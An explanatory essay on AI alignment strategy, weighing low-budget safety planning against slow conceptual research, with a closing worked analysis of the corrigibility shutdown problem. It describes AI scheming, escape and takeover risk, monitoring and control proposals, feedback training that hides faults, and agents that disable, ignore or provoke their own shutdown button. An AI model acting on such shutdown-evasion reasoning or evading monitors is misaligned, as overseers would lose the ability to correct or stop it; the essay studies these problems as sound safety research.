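# Alignment research that low-budget safety planning leaves out

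## What low-budget planning is and what it leaves out

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Developers train a modern system, a neural network made of a very large set of adjustable numbers, by rewarding outputs they like rather than by writing its goals into it line by line. They then infer from its behaviour what it has learned. They can get this wrong, because a network may behave well in every test for reasons that stop holding once it becomes more capable, or it may take on work that people cannot judge well enough to reward correctly. Researchers disagree about how bad this will be. In the mild case, developers will notice failures in use and repair them as engineers repair other faults. In the severe case, techniques that work on today's models will fail on much more capable ones, and nobody will be able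 to find and fix the failure by trial and error. *AI Risk Intro 2*, an introduction for newcomers, notes that the field has almost no precedent for such a risk and that failing on the first try might be fatal.

Some safety researchers do low-budget planning, which means they choose research on the assumption that developers will give safety little money, computing power, time or staff attention. In the best-known version, they imagine about ten worried employees inside a company that mostly does not share their worry. Planners who assume this prefer techniques that need few resources and are quick and easy to adopt. They tend to drop slow conceptual research, interpretability that aims at complete understanding, formal guarantees, and any measure that requires AI development to slow down. Whether this is sensible depends a great deal on what counts as low-budget.

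### The alignment tax

The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the extra cost, delay or lost performance that a developer accepts to make a system aligned rather than merely capable. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, with the idea and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with popularizing the term.

Suppose a company can build an unaligned system for $200 million, and then spends $500 million a year on the computing power to answer its customers. The aligned version costs another $10 million in staff and data, launches two months later, and needs 20% more computing power to give equally good answers. The upfront part of the tax is $10 million, or 5% of the building cost. The running part is $100 million a year, ten times the upfront part, for as long as the product is on sale. The delay costs little if the nearest rival is a year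 behind, but it could lose the company the whole market if the rival is a month behind.

LessWrong's reference page *Alignment Tax* describes the two extremes. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. With the maximum tax, alignment destroys all of the system's usefulness and is effectively impossible. The page also reports Christiano's account of the two possible responses: make companies and governments willing to accept the tax, or do research that reduces it to a level they will accept anyway. Low-budget planners assume this willingness is low and more or less fixed, so they work on reducing the tax.

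There is a commercial case for low-budget planning. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written when he led alignment work at OpenAI, Jan Leike argues that even a 10% loss of performance from alignment might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch suppliers. He points to OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with more conservative safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption, though he grants that the products also differed in other ways. But the alignment tax can also be negative, meaning that alignment makes a model more useful. Human raters preferred a small version of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, to a base model more than a hundred times its size, because the base model was not trained to help them.

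Recent technical papers measure something narrower. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Huang and colleagues trained a reasoning model on two safety datasets, and the dataset that made the model safer also reduced its general ability more. A later survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), finds that such losses appear under particular training and testing protocols and warns against assuming they are unavoidable. These measurements leave out delay, staff time, and the cost of finding the technique, which is most of the total cost for slow research.

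### Three meanings of "cheap"

A planner who calls a technique cheap may mean that it costs little to apply to each system, that researchers can find it quickly and inexpensively, or that its advocates can get it adopted without using up political capital or disrupting their colleagues' work. People often conflate these meanings, but in practice a technique is sometimes cheap in one sense and not in another.

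*Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) starts from the tension between "finding a solution" to alignment, after which the spending can stop, and "paying a safety tax", which sounds like spending forever. Some technologies do have solutions. One of the paper's examples is the error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can repair it when noise garbles it. The mathematics took decades to mature, and every phone now applies it with very little overhead. Computer security, by contrast, is never finished, because each advance in the underlying systems opens new lines of attack. Nobody knows which of these alignment will resemble. If it resembles error-correcting codes, years of theory could yield a method that takes almost no resources to apply.

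Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, made this point in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world?* (Addison, 2021). The post suggested that if many developers have powerful AI at about the same time, the best technical work shifts from agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goal-directed systems are, towards work on neural networks. Byrnes guessed that this assumes agent foundations, if it succeeds at all, will produce a safe design with a high alignment tax, meaning that the design takes much more time or computing power to build than an unsafe one. If so, he wrote, the research is almost certainly useless in a multipolar world, because developers might all agree to 1% more training time but are unlikely to agree to a hundred times the computing power and three extra years of tests. But Byrnes doubted the assumption,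 and doubted that people in agent foundations would accept it, though he does not work in the field himself. He also conceded that the research looks less promising if powerful AI arrives soon or grows out of today's neural networks, and both possibilities look considerably more likely now than they did in 2021. That concession is about whether the theory will arrive in time and fit the systems people build, not about how much time or computing power it would take to apply.

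A safety measure can also be ready to use but too expensive. A company could have a human expert read and approve every step that its AI agents take. That needs no new research, but at millions of steps a day no company would pay for it. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, separates "cost-competitive" systems, which cost no more to build and run than their rivals, from "date-competitive" ones, which developers can create about as soon as their rivals. He judged that training advanced AI to hold human values would be slow to get right but cheap once it worked. He thought iterated distillation and amplification, in which developers train AIs to imitate people and then build up their abilities in stages, would be available sooner but more expensive. He stressed that these were quick judgements, and a commenter replied that iterated distillation and amplification aims at an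 overhead of about 10%, though its feasibility is still an open question. Kokotajlo added in the comments that the two kinds of competitiveness vary independently and may even conflict, since well-specified schemes tend to need enormous computing power and vague ones tend to need long, cautious testing.

Cotton-Barratt is less sure that the separation matters. His measure of the tax adds research costs and application costs together because the two are probably linked in practice. They may be linked on average, but a planner picks single projects, and the link may not hold for each one.

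A safety measure can also be politically difficult, even if it uses almost no computing power and needs no research. For example, a rule that a second engineer must approve every change to the training code annoys people every day. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts this kind of difficulty as part of the alignment tax, and argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is simple to implement and does not harm the model's abilities. Its own technique, adding synthetic text to the data on which a model first trains, fits into a developer's existing process and needs no new algorithm.

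### What the filter drops

Conceptual research tries to define the problem and its solution, before or alongside experiments. Its questions include what an agent is, what it means for a system to have a goal, and what would make that system accept correction. This research fails the test of quick discovery, partly because many of its steps can't begin until earlier ones are finished. It could still pass the test of low application cost, for the reason Byrnes gave.

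Ambitious interpretability aims to explain all or nearly all of a neural network's computation. More modest interpretability extracts a few useful signals, such as an internal pattern that tends to accompany false statements. The ambitious version is slow to discover, and its cost per system is uncertain. Repeating the analysis by hand for each new model would be ruinously expensive, but the cost might be small if software could do it.

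A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof, or a proved bound on probability, that a system meets a stated specification under stated assumptions. The main complaint about such guarantees is the burden of applying them. Someone has to write the specification, describe the system's surroundings mathematically and produce the proof, and a system that permits such a proof may perform worse than one that does not. In a LessWrong thread that opens with the question *Does this imply that fewer safety people should quit leading labs*, one commenter had less hope for the work of David "davidad" Dalrymple, a leading advocate of guarantees, than for weaker, less demanding schemes, because of the implied safety tax. The commenter wrote that only techniques "that actually get deployed in time" count.

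Delay covers anything that makes more capable AI arrive later, from one company holding back a model to governments agreeing on a pause. It requires few new discoveries, although rivals who agree to pause need some way to check that each side complies. Delay fails the political test because company leaders have to be willing to give up revenue and some of their lead time (the period they can spend on safety before a less careful rival catches up).

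So "too expensive" is a different complaint in each case, and an answer to one of them may do nothing for the rest.

### A large tax on a few actions

Even a high cost of application may matter less if a developer applies safety measures only where a catastrophe could start. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, observes that the usual objection to expensive measures assumes the developer must pay for them on every action an AI system takes. If the measures make a share *f* of actions cost *m* times as much, and all actions would otherwise cost the same, the total bill rises by *f* × (*m* − 1). A hundredfold cost on 0.1% of actions adds 9.9%, or roughly the 10% that Gooen gives.

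Gooen suggests that developers find those actions by learning to recognise critical tasks, such as developing frontier AI models. They can also route dangerous work through a narrow channel, as a company does when it gives a few trusted employees access to its bank account and makes everyone else send requests. He concludes that research on systems with a tenfold or hundredfold tax might be well worth doing.

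The arithmetic is sound but very sensitive to *f*. If *f* is 1% of actions, the same hundredfold cost adds 99% to the total, nearly doubling it. The share that matters is also the share of computing power, not of actions, and a single task, such as an AI agent spending weeks designing the next model, can use an enormous amount of computing power. Gooen grants that risk could be spread across so many tasks that nobody can concentrate the spending, though he does not expect this. In the LessWrong discussion under *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, a reader asked what the "top" tasks were supposed to be the top of. An answer like Gooen's, that a database for a nuclear weapons programme needs more care than an ordinary one, is easy to accept but does not help much with the cases in between.

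Leike had made a similar calculation for AI systems that do alignment research. If that research would normally use computing power worth 1% of the cost of developing the next model, a tax of 1,000% would raise that to only 11%. He added that the tax must not compound from one generation of models to the next, and warned that delay still matters here because alignment research has to keep up with the models.

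This approach helps with methods that already exist but are expensive to run, which might include a formal guarantee for one critical component. It does not help researchers develop a theory sooner, and a pause cannot be limited to 0.1% of a company's actions.

### Choosing research by worlds

Nobody knows how hard alignment is or how much developers will spend, so planners often ask in which worlds a piece of research would help. A world here is one way the facts and the future could turn out. A project's value is the probability of each world multiplied by how much the project raises the chance of a good outcome there, summed over all worlds.

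In another example with invented numbers, alignment has an 80% chance of being fairly easy and a 20% chance of being hard. A low-budget monitoring technique raises the chance of success by 3 percentage points in the easy world and by nothing in the hard one, so it adds 2.4 points overall. A slow theoretical programme does nothing in the easy world and adds 15 points in the hard one, so it adds 3 points overall. The theory is the better bet, although it will probably turn out to have been useless. A commenter in the LessWrong thread about quitting makes the same point against the demand for quick deployment, arguing that the best bet may help only in a minority of possible futures. But if no developer has the patience to use the theory in half of the hard worlds, its value falls to 1.5 points and monitoring becomes the better bet. Much of the disagreement over low-budget planning is about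 how far to discount research that developers may not use, and about who is justified in assuming which numbers.

Kokotajlo's scenarios illustrate the method without the numbers. If one project's AI improves explosively and gives that project control of the future, timing matters more than almost anything else. A scheme that takes a hundred days longer loses even if its product is twice as capable at half the price. If AI takes over the economy gradually across several decades, there is time to get a slow scheme right, and the designs that best combine high performance with low cost win.

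Planners also have a reason to neglect the hard worlds on purpose. Suppose the chance of success, *p*, follows an S-shaped logistic curve as safety effort grows. A little more effort then raises *p* in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when the odds are even and about 0.02 when *p* is 2%. Effort therefore seems better spent in worlds where the odds are close to even than in nearly hopeless ones. But this calculation assumes that all safety effort is interchangeable and that a hard world just needs more of it. If low-budget techniques can't work in a hard world at all, more of them won't raise *p*, and only research that could work there should count. The case against low-budget planning rests on this possibility. If it is true, planners who drop conceptual research, ambitious interpretability, formal guarantees and delay have no plan for the hard worlds.

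## The case for planning around small safety budgets

The ten worried employees come from Buck Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside* (2025), which sorts the situations of AI developers by how much caution they can manage. The most cautious developer wants a less than 1% chance that its AI systems escape in their first year of use, and less than 5% even if a system tries hard to get around the safety measures. If every developer met that standard, the overall risk would be minimal, but Shlegeris expects competition will probably prevent this. A reasonable developer in a great hurry wants to be careful but has little time for it. An unreasonable developer in a hurry is bad at safety measures and doesn't want to put much effort into them. In the last case, a war for survival, the developer considers losing to its own AI as bad as losing to the enemy and takes much bigger risks.

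Shlegeris worries that a lot of safety planning concentrates on "overly optimistic scenarios where a responsible developer has a substantial lead". He wants more work on scenarios with an unreasonable developer. He thinks that if powerful AI arrives soon, some of the competing companies may have no more political will than such a developer. (Political will is how much cost and delay company leaders or governments will accept to reduce risk.) He also thinks that a few thoughtful people could substantially reduce the danger even at a company like this.

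The company he imagines talks about the risks of advanced AI now and then but doesn't take misalignment seriously, especially scheming, in which an AI system pretends to be aligned so that it can pursue other goals later. The company runs like a start-up, so people can mostly go ahead with what they want to do. The ten have some freedom but very little influence, and they keep their jobs only as long as firing them is more trouble than putting up with them.

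This leaves them with little computing power, which Shlegeris sometimes imagines as 3% of the company's total. They also can't make anyone else's job harder, because the company will roll back any measure that does. Any measure that touches other people's work has to be very simple, but inside their own team they can build things as complicated as they like. For example, they could write a program that reads the logs of the company's AI agents overnight and flags suspicious ones, but they couldn't make engineers wait for approval before starting an agent.

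The ten can gather evidence of risk to increase political will, install safety measures, or do alignment research on a model they would be fairly comfortable trusting with important decisions. They also have allies outside the company, where many more worried people will work. Shlegeris suggests that if one careless company is ahead, its more careful rivals should perhaps prioritise research that the leader can adopt over making their own systems safer. If several companies are level, the careless one's staff should concentrate on preventing a catastrophe there and leave generally useful research to people elsewhere. This scenario is an important reason why he and his colleagues at Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, study how to use AI systems safely without trusting them.

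The claim is that companies with such small safety budgets are likely to exist and that someone should have a plan for them, not that ten people and 3% are enough. A commenter on the post, who had argued for years that human-level AI would arrive between 2026 and 2028, complained that people kept planning for the 2030s because the near term felt too hard to plan for.

The view also depends on the situation not being hopeless. An earlier essay, *Success without dignity*, argues that people have a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover (AI systems seizing control) even if the safety field stops growing and produces no very surprising insights. If that is right, a modest improvement in safety measures could decide the outcome.

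### How much political will to expect

Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) applies the same thinking to the whole range of political will. Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, worked out many of the ideas in the ten-person scenario with Shlegeris. Despite the title, there are five plans, and some aim at a handoff, the point at which people let AI systems take over most safety research and the decisions about building their successors.

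| Plan | Political will | Time or resources for safety | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | 10 years | Extensive safety work while AI capabilities rise slowly and under control |
| B | The US government secures a lead | 1–3 years | Focused safety work during the lead |
| C | The leading company spends its lead on safety | 2–9 months | A fast handoff, even if it is a crude one |
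| D | A small team in a company that barely supports it | Limited computing power | Extracting useful research and preparing a plausibly safe handoff |
| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort | Almost nothing | Increasing political will |

Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are his own judgements, and nobody can check them against past cases. He considers how likely each level of political will is and how much risk would remain under it, and concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most.

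A safe but unlikely situation gets little attention because even removing all of its risk would barely lower the overall risk. To use invented numbers, if Plan A had a 10% chance of happening, research that removed all of its 7% risk would lower the overall risk by 0.7 percentage points. Suppose Plan D, with its careless company, had a 50% chance of happening and a 40% risk of takeover. Research that removed only a tenth of that risk would lower the overall risk by 2 points. Plan E leaves even more risk to remove, but hardly anyone inside the company would use the research.

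But this arithmetic treats political will as fixed. Turning a Plan D situation into a Plan B one might do more good than any new technique, and the gap between 7% and 75% suggests how much is at stake. Greenblatt has considered this possibility. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, counts him among the people behind *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposed US–China deal to delay superintelligence.

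A careless company may be the most likely case and also the one where an extra researcher would make the least difference. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) draws the same distinction for the arrival of advanced AI, between how likely a scenario is and how much a strategy would achieve in it.

Plans C and D also call for quite different research. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, which describes a Plan C scenario, assumes that a responsible company is ahead and that its leaders will make large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months. Several months is a small budget only compared with ten years. Such a company could spend weeks testing a model before a handoff or ask all of its engineers to change how they work, while the ten people in Plan D could do neither.

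### Planning with today's tools

A cooperative developer can still leave little room for slow research if it is short of time. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, imagines a company that expects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI about as capable as people across most mental work) by 2027. The company promises to carry out any safety plan he gives it, provided the delay is no more than three months. Hobbhahn thinks even a 10% chance of such a schedule is reason enough to have a plan ready.

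He then assumes that there will be no major breakthrough in interpretability or in supervising AI systems on work that people struggle to judge. He also assumes that governments will sign no major treaties, that developers will keep building AI in roughly the same way, and that safety researchers will have somewhat better versions of today's tools.

With those tools, he wants developers to achieve at least two things. They should prevent anyone from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) and prevent the model from copying them out itself. They should also make sure that the first AI to greatly speed up alignment research isn't scheming successfully. If they manage both, he hopes this AI could do a hundred years' worth of human safety research in less than a year.

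Hobbhahn's top priorities include keeping a model's written reasoning readable and honest, monitoring its reasoning and actions, learning how scheming develops, and improving tests and security. Some of this would add almost no cost, such as running thousands of simple detectors on a model's internal activity. He wants basic research on interpretability and supervision to continue, but gives it a lower priority because "figuring out the fundamentals first is too risky of a bet". He compares the plan to making sure a car at least has brakes before anyone considers seatbelts or airbags.

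Other parts of the plan are expensive. To keep a model's reasoning readable, Hobbhahn would accept twice the cost in ordinary use and up to five times the cost where the stakes are high. He admits that this may be inconsistent, since a company that refuses a delay of more than three months might also refuse to pay these costs. His plan is strict about delay and new discoveries but allows fairly high running costs, whereas the ten people have almost no budget for any of these.

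A reader of Hobbhahn's post found it plausible that governments won't react in time, but objected that assuming this removes from the plan any work that might make them react, such as demonstrating dangerous capabilities or explaining the risks to senior policymakers. The US government has sometimes changed course quickly, as when it passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A planner who assumes that nobody can increase political will has little reason to try, and so doesn't find out whether the assumption was true.

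Google DeepMind reached some of the same priorities without assuming a tiny team. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. They therefore want an "anytime" approach, meaning that the company can put its safety measures in place quickly whenever it needs them, so they concentrate on measures that fit easily into how developers already train models. They considered approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees, but write that "it is unclear that they will be ready in time".

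The anytime requirement puts some research at a greater disadvantage than other research that takes just as long. A ten-year project on monitoring would probably produce a usable monitor in the first year and better ones after that, while a ten-year project on a theory of goals might produce nothing a developer could use until the end. If powerful AI arrived in the sixth year, the developer would have a fairly good monitor and an unfinished theory.

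Shah and colleagues also limit how capable a system they plan for. They target AI that matches or exceeds the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, "setting aside goal drift and novel risks from superintelligence as future work". Goal drift is a change in an AI system's goals over time, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people. They still see no fundamental barrier that would stop AI at the human level, and they treat greater capabilities as a serious possibility.

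They can wait because they assume what they call continuity, meaning that AI capabilities will rise without large jumps as developers gradually add computing power and research effort. If they are right, a developer can test its safety measures on each new generation of models, find the mistaken assumptions, and prepare for the next few steps rather than for every possible future system. This doesn't require progress to be slow. They allow that AI systems could automate research and speed it up drastically, in which case AI would also have to do more of the safety work.

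Relying on continuity is reasonable if problems show up while a developer can still correct them. It is much less reasonable in worlds where alignment is hard, because a model that has learned to hide its goals could pass each test even as its capabilities rose smoothly.

*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* recommends looking for the plans that depend on the fewest conditions. The DeepMind approach is demanding by that standard because it requires capabilities to rise smoothly, tests to reveal the important failures, and the company to be able to fix what it finds before moving on. The low cost of each measure doesn't make any of these conditions more likely to hold.

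Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a similar routine. Developers audit a model in several ways while they are building it. If they find signs of misalignment, they quickly look for an approximate cause, return to an earlier point in late-stage training, and try again. If their attempts keep failing in the same way, they change plans and explain as well as they can why alignment seems out of reach. This routine at least includes a step for when the low-budget tools fail. But developers would then need another plan, and if it depended on ten years of research, they would need to have started that research long before.

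### Where the four kinds of work fail

A few theorists studying what would make an AI system accept correction need hardly any computing power and don't interrupt anyone else's work. They would fit easily among the ten employees, and people outside the company could do the same work. Low-budget planning leaves out this conceptual research because it is slow. Hobbhahn assumes that it will produce no breakthrough soon enough, and an unfinished theory may be no use to a company that needs protection now.

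He allows one possible case for it. If AI systems will soon be able to do research themselves, people might spend their remaining time almost entirely on conceptual work and write a hundred project proposals for the AI to carry out. He says he hasn't thought this through. The proposals would fall far short of a solution, since the AI would still have to do the research.

Ambitious interpretability fails for much the same reason. The ten could study a copy of the company's model without changing anyone's work, although 3% of the computing power might not be enough. Hobbhahn keeps the simple detectors because they can flag bad behaviour even if nobody can explain the whole network. Shah and colleagues include interpretability, but mainly to strengthen other safety measures. None of their plans depends on a complete explanation of the network.

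Formal guarantees are slow, and they also make work for people outside the safety team, who may have to redesign a system before anyone can prove something useful about it. The company Shlegeris describes would probably drop such guarantees.

A safety team can't impose a delay alone, though the ten employees can gather evidence and ask for one. Hobbhahn's company allows a delay of three months, and Plan C allows two to nine months. Only Plans A and B allow years, and those require governments to act.

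The rule against burdening colleagues is mainly an argument against delay and formal guarantees, while the shortage of time is the main reason to leave out conceptual research and ambitious interpretability. If powerful AI arrives later than these planners expect, the case for leaving out that research is weaker, even if companies are as careless as Shlegeris fears.

People who favour low-budget measures can fairly argue that an imperfect safeguard in use is better than an excellent one that isn't finished. *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* makes this argument and calls such plans the best practical hope. It concedes that they might give people an excuse to develop AI at full speed, which would be disastrous if the plans didn't work well enough. This most undermines efforts to delay AI development, because a company that believes it has a low-budget solution has less reason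 to wait for a better one.

### Whether companies would adopt cheap measures

Rohin Shah, first author on the DeepMind paper, sharply criticized the ten-person scenario in the discussion under *Ten people on the inside*. He argued that there are "approximately zero useful things" that don't make anyone's work harder. He thought Shlegeris underestimated how complicated a company's working systems are and how many constraints their builders face. Even finding out how a system works means bothering the people who run it. Another commenter agreed, adding that once something barely works, everybody moves on to the next job. Anyone who wants to change it later needs to offer a benefit that justifies the risk of breaking it.

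One reply was that Shah was relying too much on his experience at Google, which has more complicated systems than most companies, and that the ten would mostly work on AI used inside the company. Shah granted that he might be generalising too much from Google. But he was willing to bet that more employees of OpenAI and Anthropic would agree than disagree that information flows poorly by default in any fast-moving organisation of more than a thousand people. The one exception he allowed was that the ten might manage to monitor the company's internal use of AI after the fact, especially if they combined this with analyses the company wanted anyway.

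Shah also thought the ten would get much less computing power. If the company has about a thousand researchers, ten people are 1% of them and might expect 1% of the computing power. A commenter who had persuaded Shlegeris to raise the figure to 3% argued that the ten could get more than 1% because some of their projects would be so obviously reasonable. Shah instead lowered the 1% to about 0.3%, because he thought the ten wouldn't be doing the work that needs the most computing power, and the company would value their work less than other researchers' work. At a company that spends $10 billion a year on computing power, the difference between 3% and 0.3% is $270 million a year.

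Another commenter found 3% implausible because it was probably more than OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team, which was set up to work on aligning superintelligence. OpenAI had offered the team 20% of the computing power it had obtained up to then, spread over four years, and according to the commenter it later withdrew the offer. Shah didn't think the exact figure mattered much, since a team could do useful safety work with 0.3%. He was more worried about whether anyone else in the company would tolerate the measures.

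The choice of people matters too. Shah expected that ten safety researchers picked at random would probably not accomplish much, and someone conceded in reply that some of them would need unusual drive and political skill. Other commenters described ways the company could shut them out. It could keep its teams from sharing information, or stop hiring people who worry about misalignment because they cause trouble. Once AI had automated enough of the work, a small trusted group could build the most powerful systems in secret. If the ten collected evidence of danger, the company might stop them from publishing it.

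If Shah is right, planners have to discount low-budget measures as well as slow ones for the chance that nobody will use them. In the earlier example with invented numbers, monitoring was worth 2.4 percentage points, and slow theory was worth 1.5 after a discount for impatient developers. If companies adopt the monitoring only half the time, its value falls to 1.2 points, which is less than the theory's. This doesn't show that theory is the better choice, because a company that rejects a simple monitor might reject a theorist's design too.

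A company would be most likely to keep the safety measures that it wants for its own reasons. One commenter suggested measures that improve the main product, for example by catching jailbreaks, which are messages that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. But such measures address problems that customers notice. If a scheming model behaves well for customers, the company has no commercial reason to look for the scheming.

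If companies won't accept even the measures that fit a small safety budget, a Plan D situation becomes much like Plan E, where Greenblatt's advice is to work on increasing political will. That is a considerable change for a planner who was looking for techniques that don't depend on political will. It also weakens the reason for leaving out delay, since the planner now has to persuade the same company leaders and governments who would have to agree to a delay.

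## The case for slow conceptual research

Low-budget planners leave out conceptual research mainly because they expect it to finish too late. Researchers who favour it think the quicker techniques miss the main difficulty, and so wouldn't help much if alignment turns out to be hard, even if they were ready on time. These researchers include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that took up alignment around 2003; John Wentworth, who works on the mathematics of concepts; and Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents that learn.

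Wentworth, Yudkowsky and Soares no longer all recommend the same thing. Wentworth is still working on theory, and wrote in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) that his plan had changed little in several years. Yudkowsky and Soares now think people shouldn't try to solve alignment at their current level of intelligence. MIRI (2024) reported in a footnote to its strategy update that the two men would rather humanity first enhanced human intelligence, for instance by running human minds on computers, and left alignment to the resulting smarter people. MIRI's posts in autumn 2026 are mostly public warnings and policy proposals, including one that both men endorsed. So two of the best-known people who think alignment needs deep theory don't expect today's researchers to produce it.

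### Where trial and error fails

Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong, and fix it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), Wentworth argues that if this works for alignment, people will probably survive. Most of the danger must then lie in worlds where it doesn't work, so researchers trying to reduce it should focus on those worlds. Trial and error only works when people can see failures and survive them. If some alignment failures stay invisible until they are fatal, developers have to understand something about them before they test a system.

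Wentworth mentions two well-known ways this could happen. After a sudden jump in capabilities, developers would have to get the first very powerful system right on the first try. And if a system behaved well in order to deceive its developers, they would see nothing to fix. But he thinks other failures are more robust, and most of his examples involve neither a jump nor a scheming AI.

In one of them, an executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a manager's dashboard. The programmers make their software fail silently instead of reporting errors. Wentworth thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and developers train the model to get good ratings, has the same effect. It corrects the faults that raters notice and favours the ones they systematically overlook. This can happen even if the model isn't very capable.

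In another example, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator that anyone could build in a garage. The generator works, but nobody thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. More testing wouldn't prompt anyone to ask. People could ask the AI which questions they should be asking, but that helps only if they can check the answers. Wentworth compares them to a medieval lord who watches an enemy make gunpowder. If one adviser said the powder would explode and another said it would let him see distant places, the lord couldn't tell who was right because he knows too little chemistry.

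Some failures also take too long to appear for trial and error to catch them. Running an engine in a laboratory could not have revealed what leaded petrol does to people, because the harm built up over decades. Some aims are also hard to measure. In an example Wentworth borrows from Paul Christiano, a campaigner can learn by trial and error how to make Bob vote for Alice, but not how to help Bob work out whether he should.

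One objection is that organisations hide problems from themselves all the time and humanity has survived. Wentworth answers that wiping out humanity was hard with twentieth-century technology.

Critics reject different steps of the argument. Shah and colleagues expect AI capabilities to rise without large jumps, so they think developers should see milder versions of the important failures in earlier models, before it is too late. Other critics argue that trial and error can work to varying degrees, because fields differ in how quickly and clearly failures show up, and researchers can often restate a problem to make parts of it testable. They also point out that most technical progress has come from trial and error, which is a reason to expect less from other methods.

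Low-budget planners can also reject the argument's first step. People might die because nobody bothered with trial and error, even in a world where it would have worked. The careless company that Shlegeris describes could miss a failure that was plainly visible in its own logs. If much of the danger comes from companies like this, less of it lies in the hard worlds than Wentworth assumes, and a simple monitor might be more useful than a theory. This is probably the most damaging reply, because it could be true even if Wentworth is right about all his examples.

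Even where understanding has to come before the test, it might not have to come from theory. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth explains that he starts with theory because engineering typically works well in fields whose theoretical foundations are already fairly solid, since theory narrows down the designs worth trying. There are exceptions, such as steam engines, which engineers built and put to use for about a century before anyone developed thermodynamics. Many boilers exploded, and engineers could learn from the explosions because each one killed only the people nearby.

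### The shutdown problem

Conceptual research can sound vague without an example. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, study an agent that gives each outcome a numerical score, called its utility, and picks the action with the highest expected score. Almost any goal gives such an agent a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can achieve more of the goal if it keeps running.

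In their model, the agent acts once, then the programmers press a shutdown button or don't, and then the agent acts again. The programmers have two utility functions. *N* scores the agent's normal work and may contain mistakes, which is why they want a button. *S* scores how well the agent shuts down. They need to combine *N* and *S* so that the agent shuts down when they press the button, and has no reason to prevent them from pressing it or to make them press it. The agent should build other machines and programs only if those also obey the button. In every other respect, it should pursue *N*.

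The obvious combination uses *N* if nobody presses the button and *S* if somebody does. Suppose that normal work is worth 100 points, shutting down is worth 10, and there is a 50% chance that somebody presses the button. The agent expects 55 points if it leaves the button alone. If it loses 5 points by disabling the button, it will still get 95, so it disables the button. Raising the reward for shutdown to 200 creates the opposite problem. Leaving the button alone is now worth 150 on average, so the agent would rather provoke someone into pressing it and get 200. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent that couldn't reach its own button might deliberately do something harmful to get the programmers to press it.

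A reward of exactly 100 would work here, but only until the agent's prospects changed. If it won a lottery, normal operation would become more valuable and it would again want to keep running. Soares and colleagues therefore use a correction, based on an idea of their co-author Stuart Armstrong, that adjusts the reward for shutdown to match. For each first action the agent might take, the correction is:

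*f* = E[*N* | no press] − E[*S* | press]

Here E is the average score the agent expects in each case if it takes that action. When the programmers press the button, the agent gets *S* + *f* instead of *S*. Its expected score after a press is then E[*S* | press] + *f*, which equals E[*N* | no press], its expected score without a press. The agent therefore won't give up any expected score to change the chance of a press. It will also shut down when somebody presses the button, because *f* depends only on its first action and adds the same amount to the score of every remaining choice.

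Unfortunately, the corrected agent has no reason to keep its button working. Soares and colleagues imagine it writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. It can write software that halts the machines when somebody presses the button, or it can leave out that feature and save a little time. With invented numbers, the scores might look like this:

| | Software that obeys the button | Software that ignores the button |
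|---|---|---|
| *N* if nobody presses it | 99 | 100 |
| *S* if somebody presses it | 10 | −1,000 |
| Correction, *f* | 89 | 1,100 |
| *S* + *f* if somebody presses it | 99 | 100 |

The agent writes the software that ignores the button, because doing so earns it 1 more point whether or not anybody presses the button. The result is a disaster by the standard of *S*, but the correction fully offsets the agent's loss. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the gain in *N* and however large the loss in *S*.

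A developer could easily miss this failure. If they tested the agent by itself, it would shut down every time they pressed the button. They would see the problem only later, in the machines and programs the agent had built.

A stranger flaw is that the agent acts as if nobody will ever press the button, because its expected score is always the score it expects if nobody does. Suppose that *N* is worth 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches the coin, it expects 5 points on average. But if it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The expected score rises to 10, so the agent builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't change how the coin lands. A more powerful agent might commit itself to doing something destructive after every disappointment, so that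 people would shut it down.

Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online guide to alignment ideas, gives three conditions for a stable off-switch: the AI wants to preserve the switch, doesn't want to prevent anyone from pressing it, and doesn't want to cause anyone to press it. The corrected agent fails to preserve the switch, and in the coin example it wants to cause someone to press it.

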